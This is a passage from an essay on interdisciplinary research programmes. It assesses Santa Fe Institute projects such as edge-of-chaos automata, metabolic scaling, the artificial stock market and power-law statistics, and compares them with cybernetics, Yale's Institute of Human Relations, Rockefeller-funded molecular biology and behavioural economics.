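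The number of complexity institutes nevertheless grew from a couple in 1980 to about sixty in 2010, and the European Commission spent more than €100 million on the field between 2004 and 2015. Li Vigni explains this growth with the idea of a "scientific platform", a meeting place where researchers from different specialties share tools, money and prestige before returning to their own fields. Many of them belong to a minority within those fields. One French geographer told him that complexity was "a totem" for bringing people together, and that he did not feel more like a complexity scientist than a geographer.

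The idea fits the interviews well, though Li Vigni acknowledges that he has not tested it on other fields. It also does not show what the intellectual results were, since people can use a platform to get grants without learning anything from one another. His own material includes a success from the 2000s, when a few physicists used network models to forecast epidemics. Public health officials were sceptical at first, but came to accept some of the physicists as colleagues after their predictions did well.

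Cosma Shalizi, who spent five years at the institute as a graduate student and postdoctoral researcher, has a less sociological explanation. In *The Genealogy of Complexity* (2021), an old book outline that he published without updating, he argues that physics departments train more physicists than physics can employ, so some must find new subjects. He thinks most of the successes were methods of data analysis, or applications to artificial systems such as neural networks. He also complains that Li Vigni's *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* (2022) misreads his views, which is a reason for some caution about Li Vigni's summaries of insiders' views.

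### Artificial Anasazi and the search for a shared question

The institute's present leaders value it mainly as a place to find out what to work on. In *Beyond Borders* (Krakauer, 2021), David Krakauer, the institute's president, borrows an idea from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. When parents have identical genes, mixing them produces nothing new, just as two people with the same books gain nothing by swapping. Krakauer concludes that scientists first need to discover which ideas are worth exchanging, which takes a lot of time together in person.

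His example is Artificial Anasazi, a computer model of Long House Valley in Arizona, where Native American farmers lived for centuries before leaving around 1300. Krakauer writes that economists, computer scientists and archaeologists began the work without knowing what they needed from one another, and that the project made progress only after many fruitless exchanges. There had also been friction in 1993, when the institute's bulletin printed a letter to Gell-Mann questioning the assumption that archaeologists had everything to learn from complexity experts. Li Vigni attributes the letter to the archaeologist George Gumerman, who later became one of the model's authors.

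The model, which Robert Axtell and colleagues published in 2002, is agent-based. It simulates many individual households, and the overall pattern emerges from what they do. Each household grows maize and moves when it expects a harvest too small to live on. Archaeologists supplied estimates of past rainfall, soils and settlement. The simulated population rose and fell roughly as the real one did. But some simulated households stayed after 1300, so drought and poor harvests alone may not explain why everyone left.

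Marco Janssen rebuilt the model in 2009 and got similar results, but found that most of the fit came from two settings that determine how many people the valley could feed. The households' individual decisions added only a little. Archaeologists still use agent-based models, but this model's explanation is weaker than the matching curves suggest. Krakauer's account of the collaboration is plausible but hard to check, because it gives no dates and no details of the failed exchanges. He wrote it during the pandemic to argue for meeting in person. His comparison with genetics is a metaphor, since it doesn't predict how long a group should meet or who should attend.

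### The edge of chaos

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in a state such as 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed table determines each cell's new state based on its neighbours' states. Some tables soon freeze the whole row, while others make it look random. Christopher Langton, the leading advocate of artificial life, described each table by a number, λ (lambda), which for two-state cells is the share of the table's entries that produce a 1. As λ rose from 0 to ½, typical behaviour changed from frozen to repetitive, then to complex, and finally to chaotic. Langton suggested that tables capable of complicated computation would mostly lie near the border of chaos, because computation requires both storing and moving information.

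Norman Packard tested this with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly kept the best tables, then combined and mutated them. The task was to decide whether a row contained more 1s than 0s. A successful automaton would end with all 1s if 1s were the majority and all 0s otherwise. Packard's evolved tables clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two borders of the chaotic region. He concluded that evolution tends to select rules at the edge of chaos.

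Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times. Each run began with 100 random tables and lasted 100 generations, and in every generation the program tested each table on 300 starting rows of 149 cells. The final tables clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none lay in Packard's border regions.

The evolved tables stayed near the middle because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A table with a low λ turns most cells to 0, so it will sometimes wipe out the 1s even when they are the majority. A good table therefore needs a λ close to ½, whatever the relation between chaos and computation. A table that other researchers had designed by hand has a λ of exactly ½ and scored about 0.98 out of 1, while the best evolved tables reached 0.95.

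Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they did not repeat his experiment exactly, but their argument from symmetry doesn't depend on the settings. They said the argument refutes only the use of this task as evidence for the idea, not every version of the idea. Mitchell later complained to Horgan that supporters kept changing the definition in response to criticism.

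Packard's claim about evolved automata was rejected, but the phrase "edge of chaos" spread. Li Vigni lists it with "tipping point" and "emergence" among the metaphors that complexity science popularised. It has an exact meaning in one area outside the institute, the study of deep neural networks, where it refers to starting weights at which a small difference between two inputs neither fades nor grows as it passes through the layers. Researchers can calculate this border and use it to make very deep networks trainable. Their mathematics comes from the physics of random networks and does not use Langton's λ.

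The institute deserves some credit for the refutation. Mitchell and Hraber worked there, and the institute helped pay for the research, according to the acknowledgements of a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*. Bringing the claim's supporters and critics together seems to have worked well.

### Metabolic scaling

A horse uses more energy than a mouse, but less per gram. Biologists describe this with the formula R = aMᵇ, where R is the rate of energy use, M is body mass, a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Simple geometry suggests b = 2/3, because an animal's surface grows with the square of its length and its volume with the cube. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber found that 3/4 fitted better across animals of very different sizes, as *Solving the grand challenge of phenotypic integration* recounts.

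In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation based on blood vessels. A simplified version, in which every vessel splits into eight, contains the main steps:

1. The smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every species and carry the same flow. Energy use therefore rises in proportion to their number.
2. The network has to reach the whole body. When a vessel splits into eight, each branch supplies an eighth of the volume and is half as long, because a cube with an eighth of the volume has sides half as long.
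3. At each split, the combined cross-section of the branches equals that of the parent vessel, which avoids wasting the heart's effort. Each level of vessels therefore holds half as much blood as the level before it.
4. Adding one more level gives an animal eight times as many capillaries. Each earlier level also has to hold twice as much blood as the next, so the total amount of blood rises about 8 × 2 = 16 times.
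5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. The larger animal is therefore 16 times as heavy but uses only 8 times as much energy, and 16 to the power of 3/4 is 8.

The 2/3 rule would predict an increase of about 6.3 times. Real vessels usually split into two, but the exponent is the same for any number of branches. The derivation is a good example of a model template whose assumptions are explicit, so biologists have been able to challenge them one at a time.

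*Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, 2000) reanalysed data on mammals and birds and found little reason to prefer an exponent of 3/4 to one of 2/3. *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (Glazier, 2022) counted 358 studies from 1900 to 2019 that reported significant variation in the exponent, and only 22 that supported a universal 3/4. Reported values run from about 0.1 to 1.6, though most lie between 0.5 and 1. Temperature, diet, activity and the presence of predators can change the exponent.

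Douglas Glazier is a longstanding critic of the 3/4-power law. Counting studies is a crude way to test it, as its supporters point out, because the exponent can vary between species and still average about 3/4. Supporters add that narrow ranges of body size give unreliable estimates. If the law were universal, however, wider ranges should give results that fit it better, and Glazier's figures are fairly direct evidence that they don't. In a survey of 642 scaling relationships, about half differed significantly from 3/4, and the share rose to 73% among those in which the largest animals weighed at least 100 times as much as the smallest.

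The proposed mechanism is also in doubt. If blood supply limits how much energy cells use in large animals, those cells should use more once removed from the body. West and colleagues found, as the theory predicts, that the energy use of cultured cells did not depend on the size of the animal they came from. However, *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* points out that cells lose their specialised character in culture, and that fresh tissue from larger animals still uses less energy per gram.

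The universal law has therefore failed, but people with no connection to Santa Fe now use the theory behind it. It is the foundation of the metabolic theory of ecology, which uses body size and temperature to predict how fast organisms grow and populations change. *Mapping the arterial vascular network in an intact human kidney* (2025) uses the model's predictions about the width of branching vessels as a benchmark, alongside an older rule called Murray's law. *Flow similarity, stochastic branching, and quarter-power scaling in plants* describes how the model also prompted rival theories of what such networks are optimised to do.

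West worked at Los Alamos, and Brown and Enquist at the University of New Mexico. The institute gave them a regular meeting place outside any department, which probably mattered more than its general ideas about complexity. Biologists had been arguing about the exponent for decades, so by Axelrod's test the outsiders had picked a problem that a discipline already accepted.

### The artificial stock market

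The economics programme started because John Reed, the chief executive of Citicorp, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America. In 1987 he paid for a two-week workshop for ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists. The physicists questioned the economists sharply about their attachment to equilibrium. Reed then committed $1 million over four years, and the economist Brian Arthur came to lead the programme.

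Arthur, Holland and three colleagues built a simulated stock market in which traders choose between a safe asset with fixed interest and a stock with uncertain dividends. In the standard theory, all traders make the same correct forecasts, so the share price follows the dividends. In the simulation, each trader keeps many forecasting rules, such as "if the price is above its recent average, expect it to rise", and relies on those that have recently worked best. A genetic algorithm occasionally replaces the worst rules. The program sets the share price so that demand equals supply.

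When traders revised their rules slowly, the market behaved much as the standard theory predicts. When they revised their rules more often, prices went through small bubbles and crashes, and traders started to follow past price trends, though nobody had programmed them to do so. Norman Ehrentreich later found that much of this trend-following came from a bias in the way the genetic algorithm mutated the rules. Brian Arthur's group had published its design in enough detail for others to discover the flaw.

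Few economists use that model today, but agent-based modelling has lasted. The Bank of England has published an agent-based model of the British housing market to study limits on mortgage lending, and the Bank of Canada has built one of the Canadian economy for forecasting. These models remain a minority approach in economics, partly because they have many adjustable settings. Li Vigni writes that people have used Swarm, Langton's free software for agent-based models, in areas from farm production to military planning. The institute still promotes the approach, and its press has published a fourth volume of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System*, the series that began with the 1987 workshop.

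Reed's money was probably decisive. A private donor with a practical question could pay for work that economics departments had little reason to support, and keep paying long enough for a group to build something.

### Power laws

The physicist Per Bak thought he had a general theory of complexity. If someone keeps adding grains to a pile of sand, he argued, the pile reaches a critical state on its own, in which the next grain may cause an avalanche of any size. The sizes follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of avalanches of size x is proportional to x⁻ᵅ, where α is a constant. If α is 2, an avalanche twice as large is a quarter as common. Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock prices and extinctions, and concluded that they shared a cause.

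Sidney Nagel and colleagues at the University of Chicago experimented with real sand. Their pile alternated between stillness and large avalanches and did not follow a power law, though Bak replied that other experiments supported him. A more basic objection is that very different processes can produce the same distribution. Horgan points out that intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies both fit a bell curve, and nobody looks for a common cause. Shalizi thinks physicists' training misled them. They had learned that systems at a critical point produce power laws, and wrongly inferred that any system producing a power law must be at a critical point. Few of them had studied statistics, because in physics the experimenters usually analyse the data.

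Many researchers also had weak evidence that their data followed a power law at all. They plotted the data on logarithmic scales, on which a power law makes a straight line, and drew a line through the points. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published a stricter procedure. The researcher estimates α with the formula

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xₘᵢₙ)

where n is the number of observations, xᵢ is each observation and xₘᵢₙ is the size above which the power law supposedly begins. For avalanches of size 2, 4 and 8 and a minimum of 1, this gives about 1.72. But the formula returns a value for almost any numbers, including ones that have nothing to do with a power law. The researcher therefore uses a computer to generate many artificial data sets that do follow the fitted law, and checks whether the real data deviate from it more than these do. The last step is to compare the fit with alternatives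 such as the log-normal distribution, which can look almost identical on a graph.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied this method to 24 data sets that earlier authors had described as power laws. They firmly ruled out a simple power law for seven, including wealth and the sizes of forest fires. For most of the others, they could not rule out an alternative. The power law was truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in English text. In 2019 Anna Broido and Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks, many of a kind in which physicists had expected the number of connections per member to follow a power law. They found the strongest level of evidence for one in only 4% of the networks. Critics replied that the test was too strict, since the theories predict only an approximate power law among a network's best-connected members.

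The statistical method that came out of this dispute is now widely used. Neuroscientists, for instance, apply it to bursts of activity in brain tissue, and free software carries out the steps. Bak's theory still has supporters, but a straight line on a graph no longer counts as good evidence for it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who wrote the 2009 paper, had all worked at the institute, where they could see how attractive such claims were and how little they had been tested. Shalizi had by then joined a statistics department, and the correction depended on expertise that the institute's founders had not brought with them.

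## Four earlier programmes: cybernetics, human relations, molecular biology and behavioural economics

Two programmes before the Santa Fe Institute also looked for concepts that would cover living things, minds and societies alike. Yale University opened an institute with a similar aim in 1929, and the Macy conferences took it up again in 1946. Two other programmes had narrower aims. From 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation paid researchers to use the techniques of physics and chemistry on problems in biology. From 1984 the Sloan and Russell Sage foundations supported a small group of economists and psychologists who studied how people actually make decisions.

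### Feedback, information and the Macy conferences

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A device that aims itself relies on feedback. It measures how far it is off target and uses this error to set its next movement. If it corrects too strongly, it swings back and forth, and Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever do the same. Rosenblueth knew that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, often swing past an object as they reach for it.

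Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from a glass, and each correction moves it by a fixed multiple, k, of the last error. The new error is (1 − k) times the old one. With k = 0.5, the errors are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the hand closes in smoothly. With k = 1.5, they are 10, −5 and 2.5, so it overshoots but settles. With k = 2.5, they are 10, −15 and 22.5, so the swings grow. A real arm also has delays, which make overshooting more likely, but the same kind of equation describes the gun and the hand.

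Ideas like this one brought together the group that met at the Macy conferences. *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, from the University of Illinois Archives, counts ten meetings between 1946 and 1953, all but one in New York City. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for them. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had described nerve cells as units of logic, chaired them, and the regular members included von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The name "cybernetics" came from the title of Wiener's 1948 book. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) notes that only the last five meetings have written proceedings, so historians know much less about the first five.

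The publisher's page for Fremont-Smith's *Foreword* to those proceedings describes the aim as a universal theory of regulation and control. The participants met for a few days at a time, then returned to their own research with no joint project to finish, and they did not produce the theory. Even the American Society for Cybernetics concedes that the field's many versions are hard to describe as a coherent whole.

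The conferences' other universal concept was information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who attended some of the meetings as a guest, had defined it in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of message i, and H is the average information per message in bits. A toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time carries only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Shannon used this measure to calculate how fast a noisy telephone line can carry messages with almost no errors. But H does not depend on what a message means. A page of random letters contains more information by this measure than a page of a peace treaty, which is a serious drawback for anyone who studies what people say to each other.

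Researchers applied the concept widely anyway. A 1953 bibliography of information theory ran to about 800 entries. Shannon's colleague John Pierce later judged that most of the papers published through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work (Pierce, 1973, *The Early Days of Information Theory*). In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the American radio engineers' group on the subject, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in 1956 with a short note, "The Bandwagon", in which he wrote that information theory "has certainly been sold, if not oversold" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*). He expected some of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but thought researchers would have to establish each use through slow experimental work rather than by translating words into a new vocabulary.

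One of the researchers who did that work was the neurologist Lawrence Stark, who in the 1950s studied how the pupil of the eye narrows in bright light. He first shone a beam thin enough to pass through the pupil however much it narrowed, which broke the feedback loop, and measured the strength and delay of the pupil's response. From these measurements he predicted how fast the pupil would oscillate if its corrections became too strong. He then aimed the beam at the pupil's edge, where a slight narrowing blocks all the light, and the pupil oscillated at about the predicted rate.

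In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested a prediction of information theory on flies. A nerve cell has a limited range of responses, and it transmits the most information when it uses every part of that range equally often. Laughlin measured how often different levels of contrast occur in a fly's surroundings, used those measurements to calculate the best response curve, and found that cells in the fly's eye came close to it. Neuroscientists still use both feedback theory and information theory in this way, so both are lasting transfers.

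Control engineers also kept using feedback, but they hadn't learned it from cybernetics. Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier in 1927, and Harry Nyquist published his test for whether a feedback loop is stable in 1932. The contribution of the Macy meetings is also hard to judge, since anyone could read Wiener and Shannon without attending. Outside engineering and biology, cybernetics left mostly metaphors, such as the "feedback" that a manager gives an employee.

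### Yale's Institute of Human Relations

Yale's president, James Angell, planned the Institute of Human Relations with the deans of the law and medical schools. In January 1929 the Rockefeller philanthropies gave it $4.5 million for a new building, psychiatric care, and research in social science and on primates. The founders hoped that researchers from these fields would build an integrated science of behaviour and help solve social problems, but gave them no single question to work on. Mark May, a psychologist and the institute's executive secretary, complained in a report that by 1932 about 80% of the money was going to projects that were "only loosely or remotely related" (discussed in Bryson, 2015, *Mark A. May*).

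May's first remedy was to have everyone study the same people. He proposed following selected residents of two New Haven neighbourhoods, one Italian and one middle-class "Anglo-Saxon", so that psychiatrists, physiologists and sociologists would have to combine their findings. The institute tried to hire Robert Lynd, co-author of a well-known study of an American town, to lead this work. Lynd doubted that his research could coordinate so many separate studies and asked for a one-year trial first, but the institute refused. By 1935 May considered the plan a failure. The clinicians and social scientists had not studied the same families, and each group had kept to its own discipline's questions.

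The Rockefeller officers were losing patience. According to one account, Edmund Day, who ran the foundation's social science division, suggested that Yale return the money if it could not produce a coherent programme. May became director that spring and asked the senior professors to agree on a programme, but they would not. He then recruited younger researchers, whom he supported generously from a fund of about $100,000 a year, and withheld money from projects that did not fit. Edward Sapir, the linguist and anthropologist whose proposal had inspired the New Haven plan, eventually lost his funding.

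The programme that the younger researchers adopted came mainly from Clark Hull, a psychologist who had moved to Yale in 1929. Around that time Hull read Pavlov on conditioned reflexes and studied Newton's *Principia*, which strongly influenced him from then on, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Clark Leonard Hull*. He tried to give psychology a similar form, with postulates, theorems deduced from them, and experiments to test the theorems. In one of his later versions, the strength of a habit after N rewarded trials is:

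H = 1 − 10^(−0.0305N)

Each reward closes about 7% of the remaining gap between habit strength and its maximum of 1, so habit strength reaches 0.50 after 10 trials, 0.75 after 20 and 0.88 after 30. Hull then multiplied habit strength by drive, such as hunger, which predicts that a well-trained rat with no drive will do nothing.

The group set out to combine this theory with Freud's in Hull's Wednesday evening seminar. The main result was *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), in which John Dollard and four colleagues argued that aggression always results from frustration. They treated weaning, toilet training and other parts of growing up as frustrations that a culture imposes on children. In 1940 Carl Hovland and Robert Sears, also in the group, supported the argument by reporting that mobs in the American South had lynched more people in years when cotton was worth less. In 1998 Donald Green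 and colleagues extended the comparison into the Great Depression and found that the relationship no longer held.

Hull's learning theory had trouble explaining even how rats learn. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had let one group of rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. When they added food on the eleventh day, these rats almost at once did as well as rats that had been fed there from the start. The first group had apparently learned the maze without the reward that Hull's theory required. Hull could save the theory by adding a term for incentive, but such additions made it harder to test. In 1954 the psychologist Sigmund Koch showed in detail that Hull had never tied many of the theory's terms firmly to measurements.

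Historians disagree about how the institute came to depend on this theory. May's official history describes early confusion followed by the triumph of Hull's unified science. In an influential 1986 study of the institute, Jill Morawski accepted that Hull's programme had triumphed but deplored it. She thought it had reduced researchers to parts of a well-organised machine. Bryson thinks Morawski credits Hull with too much of the reorganisation and May with too little. He also argues that another approach might have prevailed, for example if Lynd had taken the job. In his account, pressure from the foundation and May's control of the budget helped put the institute in a "straitjacket". This explains why people agreed on the theory before the evidence justified it, but not why it later lost support, which probably had more to do with the experiments.

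The institute looked successful for a long time. The foundation renewed its support in 1938 with $700,000 over ten years, and Harvard's Department of Social Relations and the Ford Foundation later studied it as a precedent. Many of its young psychologists became leaders of their field. Its most durable product may be George Murdock's index of descriptions of the world's cultures, which became the Human Relations Area Files in 1949 and which anthropologists still use to compare societies. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 descends from Hull's learning curve, and in it each trial likewise closes a fixed share of a gap, here between what an animal expects and what it gets. Neuroscientists use this model, but it is a theory of learning and no longer a foundation for the social sciences.

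### Weaver's grants for a new biology

The Rockefeller Foundation also funded a programme in experimental biology that was less ambitious but had much larger results. Warren Weaver, a physicist and mathematician, took charge of the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, and the Rockefeller Archive Center dates his programme from 1933 to 1951. Until then the Rockefeller boards had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments. Of the $16 million that one board granted to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, only 1.6% went directly to research, according to Kohler's *The Management of Science*.

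Weaver began with a plan that covered everything from the atmosphere to quantitative psychology. The foundation's president removed most of it, and the trustees soon dropped earth science too. The Depression then forced Weaver to suspend the large institutional grants he had hoped to use. He was left with "project grants" of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, a form Kohler considers ideal. Most of them paid physical scientists and biologists to apply a particular technique to a particular problem. One grant went to the chemist Harold Urey and biologists at Columbia University to study living things with heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms are heavier than normal and so can be traced through an animal's body. Another helped The Svedberg adapt the ultracentrifuge, which spins a liquid so fast that large molecules sink at speeds that reveal their size.

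By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, including 16 in biochemistry and biophysics and six in genetics. He looked for fields that had already had some success and where new techniques could soon bring more. Nutrition was important, but the government and drug companies already supported it. Weaver called biophysics "still for the most part an orphan subject" because young physicists who entered it had little chance of a permanent job. He decided against building it up as a discipline. Biochemistry and genetics already had jobs, students and well-defined problems.

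Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute, a laboratory with a long record of medical discoveries, objected to almost all of this. He argued that physical and chemical methods were general tools, not a new programme, that grants would tempt scientists away from their real interests, and that physicists should not direct research in biology. He also suspected that the foundation's officers chose some projects because they fitted the plan, not because they were feasible.

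Weaver admitted in 1936 that much of the money had only added to the quantity of research. He named several grantees as evidence of a deeper influence, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. Wrinch had proposed that proteins were cages of linked rings. Pauling helped to refute this in 1939, so Weaver's list of successes included a theory that was later rejected.

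### The phage group and the fluctuation test

In 1937 a Rockefeller fellowship took the German physicist Max Delbrück to California, where he began to study bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Like his teacher Niels Bohr, Delbrück hoped that studying life would reveal paradoxes that required new laws of physics. According to Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, only he and his student Gunther Stent seem to have entered molecular biology for this reason, and no new laws appeared. Phages were a much better choice, because they multiply in less than an hour and a researcher can count them by spreading them over a dish of bacteria and counting the clear spots where bacteria have died.

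Delbrück and Salvador Luria, an Italian trained in medicine, became the centre of an informal "phage group". In 1944 Delbrück persuaded its members to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria, so that laboratories could compare results. From 1945 the group taught its methods in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which ran for 26 years. In a few weeks, physicists with no experience of biology could learn enough to begin experiments. The course taught a technique and a set of open questions, and students did not have to accept Delbrück's views on physics.

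The group's best-known experiment examined how bacteria become resistant to phages. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive and pass their resistance on. Contact with the phages might have made those few resistant, or they might have mutated at random while the culture was growing, before the phages arrived. The average number of survivors could be the same in both cases, but Luria realised while watching a colleague play a slot machine that the variation between cultures would be different.

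Suppose a researcher grows ten separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and exposes each to phages on its own dish. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If mutation causes resistance, timing matters. A mutant that appears just before the end leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutant that appears four divisions earlier leaves 16. Invented results for the two cases might look like this:

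| Cause of resistance | Survivors in ten cultures | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with phages | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 0, 6, 3, 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Earlier random mutation | 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 1, 0, 16, 8 | 3 | 24.8 |

Let m be the expected number of new mutants in the last generation before exposure. One generation earlier there were half as many bacteria, so about m/2 new mutants appeared, but each left two descendants. That generation therefore also adds m to the mean, as does each one before it. Each generation's contribution to the variance is its expected number of new mutants times the square of the number of descendants each one leaves. The last generation adds m, the one before it m/2 × 2² = 2m, the one before that 4m, and so on. With m = 0.3 and ten generations, the mean is 3 and the variance about 307. Ten dishes will usually show a smaller variance, because much of it comes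 from very early mutations that a small experiment is likely to miss.

Luria and Delbrück published the real experiment in 1943. In one run with 20 small cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance roughly 700. They also took ten samples from a single large culture, in which any early mutants had already mixed with the other bacteria. Those counts ranged only from 13 to 26, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of roughly 16, so errors in preparing the dishes could not explain the much larger variation among the small cultures.

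The same data can be used to estimate the mutation rate. If mutations occur at random with an average of μ per culture, a fraction e^(−μ) of cultures should have no mutations. Here that fraction was 11/20, so μ is about 0.6. Dividing μ by the number of bacteria in a culture gives the rate per bacterium. Microbiologists still measure mutation rates this way, for example when they study antibiotic resistance.

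The test does not prove that every mutation is random. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues argued that starving bacteria might produce useful mutations more often, and biologists spent years finding less radical explanations. But Esther and Joshua Lederberg had confirmed the result for phage resistance in 1952 by isolating resistant bacteria that had never been in contact with phages. The original experiment needed both Luria, who knew how to grow the bacteria, and Delbrück, who worked out the mathematics.

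### How much the foundation mattered

The Rockefeller Foundation credits Weaver with "launching the new field of molecular biology". Historians have debated this claim since Pnina Abir-Am challenged it in 1982. As García Deister (2011) explains in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, Abir-Am accepts that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, which she describes as colonisation by a more prestigious field. But she argues that steady funding between 1930 and 1960 does not show that the foundation created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. The Second World War had changed who paid for research and why, and in her view the foundation's contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real.

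Four historians replied. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation had used its choice of problems, methods and experimental systems to try to change what biologists counted as an explanation. John Fuerst thought that physics had supplied many of the problems as well as the techniques. Olby accepted that prestige played a part but was not convinced that the work with instruments lacked biological thinking. Kohler's archival research further supports the foundation's side. Weaver mostly passed over the established leaders of American biochemistry, and by the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from his programme, could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

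*Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* points out that much of the dispute is about how to define molecular biology. When Weaver introduced the term in 1938, he meant any study of the fine structure of living things with modern instruments. After James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, many scientists used it more narrowly for the study of how genes carry information and direct the making of proteins. Weaver clearly helped to create the broader field. His influence on the narrower one was less direct, because most researchers in the 1930s still thought that genes were made of protein, and no plan drawn up then could have aimed at the genetic code. But the narrower field depended on Delbrück and on work with X-ray crystallography and isotopes, all of which the foundation had funded.

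### Psychology in economists' own mathematics

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky met Eric Wanner, a psychologist and officer of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation who wanted to connect psychology with economics. Kahneman later recalled telling him that there was no way to spend a lot of money honestly on this. They advised Wanner to support the few economists who were willing to listen to psychologists, rather than psychologists who wanted economists to hear them. Sloan's programme began in 1984, and one of its first grants let the economist Richard Thaler spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. When Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986, he took the programme with him.

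In 1992 the Russell Sage Foundation set up a Behavioral Economics Roundtable of about ten researchers, including Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and several prominent economists. It gave small grants to young researchers and from 1994 ran two-week summer schools, usually every other year, mostly for doctoral students in economics. Those students could return to economics departments and compete for ordinary jobs, unlike many of the young complexity scientists whom Li Vigni interviewed.

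The central theory was older than the programme. Kahneman and Tversky had published prospect theory in 1979 in *Econometrica*, one of the most mathematical journals in economics. Their target was expected utility theory, in which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome, u, by its probability and adding up the results. They asked 95 people to make two choices between imaginary gambles in Israeli pounds:

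- 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.
- 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), which is the opposite of the second preference. No utility function can fit both preferences, so an economist could not explain the results by assuming unusual tastes.

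Prospect theory keeps the form of the old calculation and replaces its parts. For a gamble with outcomes x and y and probabilities p and q:

| Theory | Value of the gamble | What x and y measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p × u(x) + q × u(y) | Total wealth |
| Prospect theory | π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y) | Gains and losses from a reference point |

The function π gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The function v is steeper for losses than for gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated v as x^0.88 for a gain and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of the same size. In a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the gain has a value of about 63 and the loss about −129, so a typical person refuses if the two chances receive equal weight. The prize would have to rise to about $251 before that person accepted.

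Expected utility theory can explain such a refusal only if people also make absurd choices about larger bets. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that a person who maximises expected utility and turns this bet down at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The proof used only economists' own theory, and they could check it line by line.

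Researchers have tested prospect theory much more thoroughly than most borrowed frameworks. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with amounts converted to local currencies. The results held up for 94% of items, though many effects were smaller than in the original study. In 2024 Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 published estimates of loss aversion and found that, on average, losses counted about twice as much as equal gains.

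These studies confirm a pattern in people's answers but not its cause. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people often give rare events too little weight when they learn probabilities by trying a gamble repeatedly instead of reading a description. Ryan Oprea reported in 2024 that people make similar errors when they value complicated sums that involve no risk, which suggests that difficulty with the calculation is part of the explanation. His critics reply that many participants misunderstood the instructions.

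The evidence for the best-known application, the "nudge", is weaker. A nudge, in the sense that Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008, changes how a choice is set up without forbidding any option or changing the costs much, as when an employer enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of such techniques and found a substantial average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to correct for journals' preference for positive results and estimated an effect of only 0.04, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

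Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided most of this problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two American "nudge units" had run, with about 23 million participants in total. The average nudge raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. An increase of 1.4 points can still be worth having if it costs almost nothing. Effects also vary widely by type of nudge, and automatic enrolment usually changes behaviour much more than a reworded letter. Prospect theory does not predict how large any of these effects should be, so small ones are only weak evidence against it.

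### Comparing the four programmes

| | Cybernetics | Human relations | Molecular biology | Behavioural economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
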